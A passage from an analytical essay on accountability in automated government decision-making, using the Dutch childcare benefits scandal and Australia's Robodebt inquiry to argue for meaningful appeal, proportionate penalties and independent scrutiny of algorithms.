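A Dutch case shows what can happen when a scheme has democratic authority but the people it affects cannot effectively challenge it. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts who advise European governments, examined the case at the Dutch parliament's request and described it in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021).

Under a 2005 law, the tax office paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked their claims later. Parents had to prove they had paid the rest themselves. If a parent could not prove part of that payment, the tax office demanded the whole year's allowance back, even if she had acted in good faith. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not document a payment of €200 might have to repay it all. The tax office could reclaim allowances going back five years, and some families had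 received about €30,000 a year.

Software helped to choose whom to investigate. It was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Citizenship was one of its many indicators, so it picked out people of foreign origin for closer checks. Parents who wanted to know what they had done wrong could complain only through a call centre, and from 2013 its staff apparently had instructions not to help them. Between 2012 and 2019, the authorities labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence. A later review found the label unjustified in 94% of cases. These included cases where officials had not recorded or explained their reasons, so some of the people labelled without justification may still have made mistakes.

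The scheme met most of the democratic view's requirements. An elected parliament had passed the law, and ministers answerable to parliament ran the tax office. Parents could go to court, and some won, but the tax office appealed. For years, until October 2019, the highest administrative court upheld the office's all-or-nothing approach and the ruinous repayments that resulted. The data protection authority later found that the risk model had broken privacy law and relied on discriminatory data.

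The software was only part of the problem, because it screened cases while officials and judges applied the harsh rule. This makes the case more troubling for anyone who defends an AI benefits officer by its accuracy. A perfectly accurate AI, correctly applying the rule as the court then understood it, would have demanded the full sum from every one of these parents, and sooner. Human officials could in principle have noticed that the results were absurd and refused to continue, though most evidently did not.

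The tax office's chief legal adviser did object, warning of serious problems in an internal memo in 2017. Parliament did not receive the full memo until December 2020. Without it, the legislature could not judge how officials were using the power it had given them, which is the kind of failure Lazar's requirement is meant to prevent. The government resigned in January 2021. The Venice Commission still considers the Netherlands a well-functioning state with strong safeguards for the rule of law, which suggests that similar failures could happen in many other countries.

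A right to appeal is not enough to prevent them. The person who hears the appeal must be able to reduce a disproportionate penalty, which Dutch law barely allowed until parliament widened its hardship clause in 2020. Outsiders must also be able to examine the system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated an Australian programme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. It recommended that agencies using automated decisions offer a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Dutch parents already had a path to review, but independent experts with access to the risk model could have discovered its use of citizenship years earlier, without waiting for a parent to suspect it.
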